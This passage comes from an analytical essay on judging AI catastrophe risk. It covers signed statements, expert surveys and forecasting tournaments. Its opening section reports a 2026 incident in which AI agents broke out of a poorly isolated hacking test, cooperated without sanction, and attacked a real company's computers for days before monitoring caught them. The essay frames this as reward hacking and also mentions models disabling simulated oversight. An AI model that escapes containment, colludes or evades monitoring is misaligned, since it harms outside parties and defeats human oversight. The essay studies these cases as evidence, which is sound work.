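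The break-in was direct evidence for some disputed claims. In February the Report cited models that disabled *simulated* oversight in laboratories, and it said such models typically failed in basic ways or got caught. In the break-in, agents got past the limits of a test and into a real company's computers. The Report also mentioned worries that agents might collude, but it found little empirical evidence for them. The break-in is a documented case of unsanctioned cooperation on a large scale. Some sceptics had argued that monitoring would identify and prevent dangerous behaviour, but in this case it did not do so in time.

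The case does not meet the Report's definition of loss of control, because regaining control was neither impossible nor, as far as anyone has reported, extremely costly. It also does not show that agents can keep themselves running when people try to shut them down. One incident is not enough to estimate how often such things will happen, or to determine whether more capable systems would be harder to stop.

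People who worry about loss of control can point out that all three of the Report's conditions were present to some degree. The agents had the skills, used them in a way nobody had intended, and were in surroundings that gave them the opportunity. The title of the UN Panel's September brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, suggests this reading. They might add that if pursuing a test score was enough to produce an attack on an outside company, a system doesn't need hostile goals to be dangerous.

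A sceptic can reply that OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test and failed to isolate it properly. Hacking during such a test is little evidence of how an office assistant would behave. On this view, the incident was a serious security failure of a familiar kind, and the remedy is better isolation. METR's finding about the scoring also fits this reading. The Report already describes "reward hacking", in which a model finds a shortcut to a good score without doing the intended task, and the break-in looks like an unusually harmful example.

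The sceptic better explains why the agents attacked anything at all, but accounts less well for how hundreds of supposedly isolated agents worked together and why days passed before their developer knew. Sceptics who relied on monitoring therefore have to revise their views more than those who doubt that AI could ever keep people from regaining control.

The incident could widen the disagreement between Anna and Ben from the earlier example. Ben might think it was three times as likely to happen if future systems will be uncontrollable as if they won't be. He would then raise his probability that they will be uncontrollable from 50% to 75%, while Anna, who blames the badly sealed test, would stay at 1%.

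## What a signed statement shows: the 2023 extinction statement and those after it

Two weeks after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down. Anna and Ben could both have signed it, because signers only had to agree that the world should be able to slow down if necessary, and did not have to say how likely a disaster was.

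Signed statements work very differently from assessments. The organisers fix the text before most signers see it, and signers cannot change it. The organisers then invite particular people to sign, open the list to everyone, or do one and then the other. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before it published its March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, and then let anyone add their name. No evidence comes with the text, so readers can't trace a claim back to a chapter, as they can with an IPCC summary. There is also nowhere to record dissent, so readers can't distinguish someone who read the text and thought it foolish from someone who never heard of it.

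### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the 22-word extinction statement on 30 May 2023. Its signers hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they rank the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* gives the organisers' two aims. They wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern, so that each would know that the others knew.

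Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told reporters that the text was short so it could unite people who shared a general worry but disagreed about particular risks and remedies. He thought a long list of proposals would have diluted the message.

Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signers. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Climate scientists and specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology signed too. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers verified signatures by email or personal contact.

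No leader of Meta signed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Hinton and Bengio for related work. He wrote at the time that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, but the list of signatories did not show readers that LeCun disagreed.

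The 2023 statement gives no probability, so a person who puts the risk at 1% can sign alongside one who puts it at 50%. It gives no date either, and signers may expect the danger in five years or in a hundred. It names no cause, so some signers may have been thinking of losing control of AI and others of terrorists who use AI to design a virus. Because it proposes no remedy, one signer might want a ban while another might want their own company to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

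Each omission removes a reason to refuse to sign. Suppose the organisers had added a clause on each of these four points, and that 80% of the people willing to sign the short version would have accepted any given clause. If their opinions on the clauses were independent, only 41% would have accepted all four. Someone who accepts one clause is probably more likely to accept the next, so the loss would be smaller. By leaving the clauses out, the organisers got more signatures but learned less about what the signatories believed.

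### Do specific demands put signers off?

Other organisers have asked for more. The table compares the extinction statement with four of their texts.

| Statement | Main claim | Signatories | Demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI companies are in an "out-of-control race" | Over 50,000 within two months | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model | No pause, but a wide public debate |
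| Extinction statement, May 2023 | The risk belongs with pandemics and nuclear war | Over 350 at launch | None beyond making the risk a priority | The Bletchley summit five months later, though the link is unproven |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | AI's current course is dangerous | Over 200 prominent people at launch, later over 300 | An international agreement on limits by the end of 2026 | The deadline is still ahead |
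| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Nobody should build AI that outsmarts people until it is safe | Over 700 at launch, later 134,015 | A ban until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Companies kept developing more capable AI |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Automated AI research may outrun human control | 1,134 company employees at launch | US support for an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within a day |

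The pause letter and the call for a ban have the longest lists of signatories, despite their specific demands, because anyone could sign them. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 names on the day the Superintelligence statement appeared. The Center for AI Safety later reported over 50,000, and the Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015. The wording stayed the same, so the growth reflects how long the list was open and how hard people promoted it.

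Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the 2023 extinction statement, which asked nothing specific of them. None of them signed the call for a ban or the pause letter, which would have stopped their companies' most important work for half a year. Amodei did sign Pacing the Frontier, whose demand is fairly specific but requires nothing of a company until governments have built the tools and decided to use them. Company heads seem to care less about how precise a demand is than about what they would have to give up.

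Their employees may be braver. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* describes how hundreds of people asked their employers to refuse the Pentagon's demand for permission to use the companies' models for mass surveillance within the United States and for killing without human oversight. Their request was precise, and granting it might have cost the companies government business.

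The call for a ban drew support from people who probably agree on little else. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, among the first signers.

In *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross. According to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*, the text does not specify the limits and only suggests some, such as a ban on using AI to design bioweapons. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reports that scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the call. They might have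 been less willing to sign if the text had specified a limit that their employers were about to cross.

Five statements can't settle the question, because they also differ in their dates, organisers and who was eligible to sign. To test it fairly, researchers would show several versions of one text to similar groups and count how many people in each group signed.

### What signers of the pause letter thought

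Soon after the pause letter appeared, Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some of its early signers why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they emailed 143 people, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. They found hardly anyone who had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter warn about.

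Some signers had serious objections to the text. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One signer admitted not having read all of it. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, described a more common attitude, which is to weigh up a document like this and sign if on average it fits what you believe.

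Several of these signatories hoped to get the attention of regulators, and others hoped to get the public's. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. All of them thought that AI was developing too fast, but many were worried about misinformation, fraud or lost jobs. James Koppel, who did worry about extinction, argued that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

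The study has weaknesses, most of which Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge. It was coursework, not peer-reviewed, and they approached only early signers, with extra effort to reach those at MIT. People with reservations may also have been more eager to explain themselves. So we can't conclude that most of the 50,000 signers had doubts, but a handful of clear cases is enough to show that a person can sign a letter while rejecting much of it.

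The extinction statement is only one sentence long, so nobody could sign it while disagreeing with most of what it says. A signature on a short text is therefore better evidence that the signer accepts all of it than a signature on a long one, but it shows agreement with far fewer claims.

The organisers of Pacing the Frontier let signers add comments. A copy of the list from launch day, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), preserves 70 of them. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think AI was yet advancing dangerously fast. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a careless attempt to slow AI could do more harm than good, and Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what "pacing" meant. Reporting only the total would have hidden these differences. The comments are an improvement, but they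 leave no room for people who refused to sign.

### The critics and the replies

Critics usually complain that these statements are vague, serve AI companies' interests, or distract from the harm AI is already doing.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants far stricter limits on AI, went through Pacing the Frontier clause by clause. He objected in particular to the phrase "emerging risks" because he suspected that the public would think of incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, while many signers meant machines that might replace humanity. He wanted the text to say that society may need the option to *stop* before automated research gets out of control.

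In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Soares about the danger but defends the wording. He thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and that stronger wording would have lost support, including many signers if the letter had said "stop". The organisers also tied the request to the government's existing monitoring of new models, which he reads as an attempt to make it appeal to the White House.

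This ambiguity led to misreporting within a day. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) announced a demand for a slowdown that is not in the text. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* correctly reported that the signers had not called for a stop or a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, found the language "slightly vague" and quoted Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many signers and said they did not want a pause. Clyde's comment shows that at least one signer wanted something close to a pause.

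Critics have questioned the companies' motives since the day the extinction statement was released, when the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether it was a marketing ploy. A company that warns its product could end the world is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful. Established companies may also welcome strict rules, since they can afford to comply and newcomers can't. And signing a statement that proposes no remedy lets executives appear responsible without changing anything.

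Defenders can point out that the signers in 2023 included over a hundred professors of AI, most of whom had no product to sell. They can also argue that a company may sincerely want to slow down but be unable to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how rivals overtake a company that slows down alone. Executives who think this would ask for government action whether or not it helped their business.

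An interested party can be right, so the complaint does not show that the warning is false. But it does reduce what we can learn from some signatures. If an executive would have signed whether or not the danger was real, the signature should not change Anna's odds. A signature from someone who stood to lose by signing, such as an employee defying an employer, deserves more weight.

In March 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that the pause letter was a distraction, calling it a misleading text about science-fiction dangers that ignored the real risks. In the press release for the extinction statement, Hendrycks replied that the world had to deal with both immediate and extinction risks. He named malicious use and misinformation among the immediate ones, and argued that people had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 either. His reply shows that he did not want to neglect present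 harms, though the 22-word statement does not mention them.

Struckman and Kupiec's interviews showed that many signers of the pause letter were mainly worried about the same present harms as its critics, so the two groups were closer than they seemed. But the critics could also object that the organisers had used the names of people who feared fraud and unemployment to support a letter largely about losing control of AI.

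### What a count of names proves

The extinction statement has 350 signatories, but nobody has published how many other people saw it and declined to sign. The list would look the same whether the organisers approached 400 people and 88% agreed, or approached 10,000 and 3.5% agreed. A survey avoids this problem when its organisers start from a defined group and record who did not answer.

For Pacing the Frontier, we at least have a rough idea of the group the signers came from. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) confirms that all 1,134 signers at launch worked for companies building advanced AI. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, divided each company's signers on the evening of the launch by its number of employees on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind, or about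 4% for the three together. The other 96% didn't necessarily disagree. Many had probably not seen the text, others may have been afraid to sign, and the most senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. We can infer only that support among the staff as a whole was probably at least 4%.

A long list also looks more impressive than it should if the signers depend on one another for their opinions. When we average many experts' estimates of the same risk, independent errors tend to cancel, but errors that come from the same papers, teachers or employers remain however many experts we add. If *n* judgements have errors that correlate at *r*, their average is only as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judgements. The values of *r* in this table are illustrative.

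| Number of names | Effective number if *r* = 0.05 | Effective number if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 350 | 19 | 3 |
| 1,134 | 20 | 3 |
| 134,015 | 20 | 3 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, so names beyond the first few hundred add almost nothing. Ten people whose errors were independent would count for more than 134,015 people whose errors had a correlation of 0.3. This is a good reason to prefer Miller's diverse group to a large one. The formula also overstates the weight of a signed list, because it assumes a fair sample of experts, and a signed list contains only those who agreed.

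There are plenty of reasons to expect the signers' opinions to be correlated. When Pacing the Frontier launched, nearly half of its signers worked at Anthropic. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, OpenAI had already called for an international body that could slow AI development if necessary, in a post by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who then also signed the July statement. Employees may have followed their bosses, or bosses may have listened to their employees, but either way their opinions were not independent.

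The lists also share people. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan signed the extinction statement as professors at Berkeley and Pacing the Frontier as executives at Meta and Google. Meta was notably absent in 2023 and had 62 signers in 2026, but at least one of them had already signed in 2023 while working elsewhere, so not all of the increase reflects changed opinions. Bengio signed the Global Call, and Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations, five months before they became co-chairs of the UN Panel. The Panel and the Global Call are therefore not fully separate authorities.

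A long list of signatures can prove little, as the Oregon Petition on climate change shows. The chemist Arthur Robinson began circulating it in 1998. It urged the United States to reject the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gas emissions and denied that there was convincing evidence that human emissions would cause catastrophic heating. Frederick Seitz, who had attacked Santer's chapter two years earlier, wrote a letter in support. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including over 9,000 with doctorates, far more scientists than have ever worked on an IPCC report.

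The organisers themselves counted only 39 climatologists among the signers. Pranksters also got Charles Darwin and one of the Spice Girls onto the list for a while. In 2001 *Scientific American* sampled 30 of the 1,400 signers who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject, and could identify 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, but only one of these was an active climate researcher. Six would no longer sign, and three did not remember the petition.

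Supporters of the AI statements can fairly reply that their lists are better, since the organisers of the extinction statement checked identities and many of the signers are leading AI researchers. But knowing how to build an AI system does not make someone good at predicting whether it will cause extinction, which also requires knowledge of biology, weapons and how governments behave. More importantly, climate scientists did not need a longer list to answer the Oregon Petition, because they had temperature records and fingerprint studies. Nobody can check a statement about extinction against comparable evidence.

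Rival lists of signatories have also appeared within AI. Shortly before Pacing the Frontier, other people in the industry published an open letter defending open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic had not signed the letter and that the company published its own position three days later. A minister who received both letters in the same month could not decide between them by counting names.

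Signatures can, however, refute the claim that no serious expert holds a view. Once Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading companies had signed the May 2023 statement, one could no longer dismiss the fear of extinction from AI as the view of a few eccentrics, no matter how many others refused to sign. Jeff Klingner of Google hoped that Pacing the Frontier would do something similar for the idea of slowing down. He wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at the various companies, and in China and the United States, can see that the others want it too.

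The signatures also show that people can hold such a view openly without ruining their careers, though not everyone feels safe. At launch, 267 of the 1,134 signers of Pacing the Frontier withheld their names, even though the head of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI gave theirs.

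## Whether surveys and structured debate bring forecasts of AI risk together

Survey researchers ask people directly how probable they think an AI catastrophe is, which a signature on a public statement does not show. Some researchers have also had people with very different estimates debate one another for weeks, but the participants' forecasts hardly changed. These debates were a fair test of whether discussion can produce agreement, because the participants had plenty of time and could read each other's reasoning. In one project, the organisers also rewarded them for persuading others.

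### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran a contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups of participants. The experts had studied AI or some other possible cause of catastrophe, while the superforecasters had been unusually accurate on short-range questions, mostly about world politics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, about half from each group.

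Participants first made their forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate teams before the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) recounts. Finally, the merged teams read one another's written reasoning. Participants could revise their forecasts along the way.

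Forecasts about 2100 are hard to reward because the forecasters will probably die before anyone can score them. For distant questions, the organisers therefore rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. They also rewarded written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. These incentives gave participants a reason to understand the other side, but did not directly reward accurate forecasts of extinction.

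At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither group had persuaded the other much. The two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years but disagreed about how likely it was to cause extinction.

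The blogger Scott Alexander suggested an innocent explanation, that many participants had perhaps never met the arguments about AI and extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, might not be enough to absorb them. By the time he wrote this in July 2023, the institute had already run a second project, which dealt only with AI and provides a test of his idea.

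### Eight weeks on one question

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The researchers chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the gap between their views does not measure how divided the field is.

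The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was defined as either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
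| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |

Even the drop from 25% to 20% was partly due to outside events. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap well, because each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately. The study later passed peer review and appeared in *Risk Analysis* as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

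The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The Hugging Face break-in did not resolve this question, since it did not show that agents can avoid shutdown.

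A question that narrows the gap by much more than 5% on average is hard to find, because two people who revise consistently and consider an answer equally probable can't expect it to bring them closer. Suppose a sceptic at 1% and a worried person at 25% both think there is a 20% chance that some warning sign will appear. If it does, the sceptic will move to 3.4% and the worried person to 35%. If it doesn't, they will move to 0.4% and 22.5%. The gap will then be either 31.6 or 22.1 points, and the probability-weighted average is 24 points, the same as today. The two can expect to move closer only if they expect different answers, so that one of them will be surprised. The actual answer could still narrow the gap by far more than the 5% average.

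A second obstacle is that news that settled one group's doubts would often leave the other group unmoved. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Each group also found it highly informative whether its own peers would change their minds. This can be sensible, because a trusted colleague who changes position has probably learned something. But it also means that members of a camp tend to move together, so their opinions are worth less as separate evidence.

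The groups were closer on some questions than on their headline forecasts. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. For a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or widespread misery, the concerned group's median forecast was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

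The two groups reached these dates from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for large mammals when humans spread. Eight weeks of discussion made this difference clearer but gave neither group a way to show that its starting point was right.

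### Who has been right so far?

The two groups' records so far give outsiders no reason to prefer one long-range forecast, 3% or 0.38%, over the other. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These questions covered subjects such as nuclear weapons, renewable energy and scores on AI tests. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and the experts did about equally well overall.

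Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. The superforecasters gave roughly a 2% chance, and the experts 9%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and this happened in July 2025. The result counts slightly in the experts' favour, but someone who correctly predicts when AI will solve olympiad problems may still be wrong about whether later systems will kill people.

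### Larger surveys

The tournament and its sequel involved fewer than 200 people. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed much larger groups since 2016, with 352 respondents in the first round, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. It published its fourth round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. For that round, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI research venues, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% replied. Their answers date from December 2024, long before the break-in at Hugging Face or any of the systems involved in it.

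The respondents put a median probability of 10% on future AI advances causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A year earlier the median had been 5%. A minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

The spread of the forecasts matters more here than the median. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) re-examines the responses of the 1,321 people who answered the general version in 2023. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. With answers that far apart, the field has no common view, and a rise in the median does not show that one is forming. The respondents also disagreed about what to do. In the 2024 round, 34% preferred faster AI development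 worldwide over the next five years, 34% preferred slower, and 29% were content with the current speed.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to an earlier round because asking people to put a number on extinction already suggests that it is a serious possibility. AI Impacts replies in an account of its methods that it asked about such outcomes in four wordings in 2023, and that the median answer was 5% for three and 10% for the other. This is a fair answer to the charge that one loaded phrase produced the result, but all four wordings mention extinction. Wording clearly has large effects elsewhere in the survey. In the 2024 round, researchers thought machines had an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they didn't expect an even chance of machines being able to take over every *occupation* until 2098.

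Nonresponse could bias the figures in either direction. Worried researchers may be more willing to answer, but AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to, are probably underrepresented. Portfolio also mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about fraud or unemployment from day to day.

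In its newer panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asks the same experts and superforecasters repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. In May and June 2026 they forecast the probability that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers without the number of respondents:

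| If AI progress to 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

By the median expert's figures for 2050 and 2100, the risk is five times higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. Two people who accepted those figures but were certain of opposite scenarios would therefore differ by a factor of five. The sceptics and the concerned participants of 2023 ended up differing by a factor of more than 160. They were forecasting a more extreme outcome, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the speed of AI progress by 2030 explains only a small part of such gaps. The experts also disagree about speed. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, though a commenter argued that the researchers had misreported the responses.

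The superforecasters on this panel gave a 70% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the general public. At least on this evidence, superforecasters don't give lower numbers than experts for everything that could go wrong with AI.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They gave one of these risks, dangerous AI capabilities, a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody takes new precautions. Such harm could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or something like the worldwide collapse of democracy.

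That figure is hard to reconcile with the forecasts of the institute's panel. Its experts gave a 62% chance that an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage would occur by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it occurred, would come by 2031. Together these imply a chance of about 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts thus gave a catastrophe from one source a higher probability than the panel gave an event from any source that could be far smaller. Some of the difference may come from the intangible harms that only Saeri and colleagues counted, and from their use of means instead of medians. But a minister who had seen only one of these studies would have a very different idea of what experts expect from a minister who had seen only the other.

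### Do sceptics lack information?

Field (2025) argues in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that the important difference is in how people think of AI. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, and 111 replied. He found that their opinions clustered. Some saw AI as a tool that people can switch off and thought the catastrophic risks were overstated. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

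The clusters overlap a good deal. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two are consistent, because a person can believe that a danger deserves attention and also that people exaggerate it.

Field also tested how well respondents knew AI safety terms and found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. People who knew the idea better were less likely to think that others overstate the risks, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

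His evidence for this is weak. The correlation was −0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Ignorance may explain why some researchers have never thought about the matter, but it doesn't explain the views of the sceptics in the 2023 project, who had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, understood the arguments, and kept their forecasts at about 0.1%.

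Field then gave each participant one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to show that the reading had caused it. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, so he could easily have missed a small effect. A large effect from five minutes' reading would have been surprising, given how little eight weeks had achieved.

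### Averages and agreement

Journalists often report a median or mean as what "experts think". Any set of numbers has an average, however far apart they are, so an average can't show that anyone agrees. *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981), by the philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner, describes how averaging could lead a group's members to actually agree on one number.

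In their model, each person gives every member of the group, including themselves, a weight based on how much they respect that member's judgement. Each person's weights add up to 1. Everyone then replaces their opinion with the weighted average and repeats the step with the new opinions. Suppose A puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and gives their own view a weight of 0.9 and B's a weight of 0.1. B puts the risk at 30% and gives their own view a weight of 0.8 and A's a weight of 0.2. After one round, A's estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%, and B's is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 1% = 24.2%.

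| Round | A | B | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| 1 | 3.9% | 24.2% | 20.3 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 20.1% | 14.2 |
| 3 | 7.4% | 17.3% | 9.9 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 11.2% | 0.8 |

Each round reduces the gap between A and B by 30%, and both end up at about 10.7%. A's original opinion counts for two thirds of the result and B's for one third, because B gives A twice as much weight as A gives B. This happens without any new evidence, as when Anna and Ben deferred to each other.

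Lehrer and Wagner argued that someone who respects a colleague's judgement but then stops averaging treats the colleague's revised opinion as worthless. The obvious objection is that A already allowed for B's judgement in the first round. B's new figure of 24.2% adds no new information and is partly based on A's own opinion, so averaging again counts the same opinions twice.

The model also favours people who resist changing their minds. If we treat the changes in forecasts during the 2023 project as a first round of averaging, the concerned group gave the sceptics a weight of about 0.2, while the sceptics gave the concerned group less than 0.001. Repeating the averaging until the forecasts converged would leave everyone at about 0.2%, almost exactly where the sceptics began. That would be a consensus in Lehrer and Wagner's sense, and it would mainly reflect who had refused to change their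 forecasts. It could still be rational if the weights reflected how reliable people are, but nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes from which to work out such weights.

One can also combine A's and B's opinions without asking either to change. The simple mean of 1% and 30% is 15.5%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which for two forecasts is the square root of the product of their odds. With odds of 1 to 99 and 3 to 7, this gives about 6.2%. This method treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as a large one, which seems right for rare disasters. However, a single answer of 0% makes the result zero for a group of any size, and some of the AI Impacts respondents did answer 0%. The same two opinions have now produced 6.2%, 10.7% and 15.5%, depending on the method.

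Artificial agreement can also come from shared sources. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was 10%, with 90% of the models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human answers varied five times as much. The models were probably trained on much the same texts, which may have included the published surveys, and Kauk warns that they may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people. This could mislead anyone who asks a chatbot what experts believe.

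### Should governments use the numbers?

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue in a 2024 essay that such probabilities are "too unreliable to inform policy". An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction, and other extinctions are poor comparisons. The risk of an asteroid strike can be calculated from physics, but there is no comparable theory for AI. This leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork that numbers make look falsely precise. They add that a government that restricts what people may do should give them reasons they can examine, rather than rely on somebody's hunch.

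They also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions shows skill with very small probabilities, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose two forecasters answer 38 independent questions, as many as the institute could score in 2025, each about an unlikely disaster. One says 1% every time and the other says 0.1%. If the first is right, there is a 68% chance that none of the disasters happens, and if the second is right, the chance is 96%. A record with no disasters would therefore favour the second forecaster by only 1.4 to 1. Telling them apart with much confidence would take several hundred such questions, and the disasters would have to be as well defined as tournament questions are. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that real situations are messier than the carefully worded questions on which forecasters have proved themselves.

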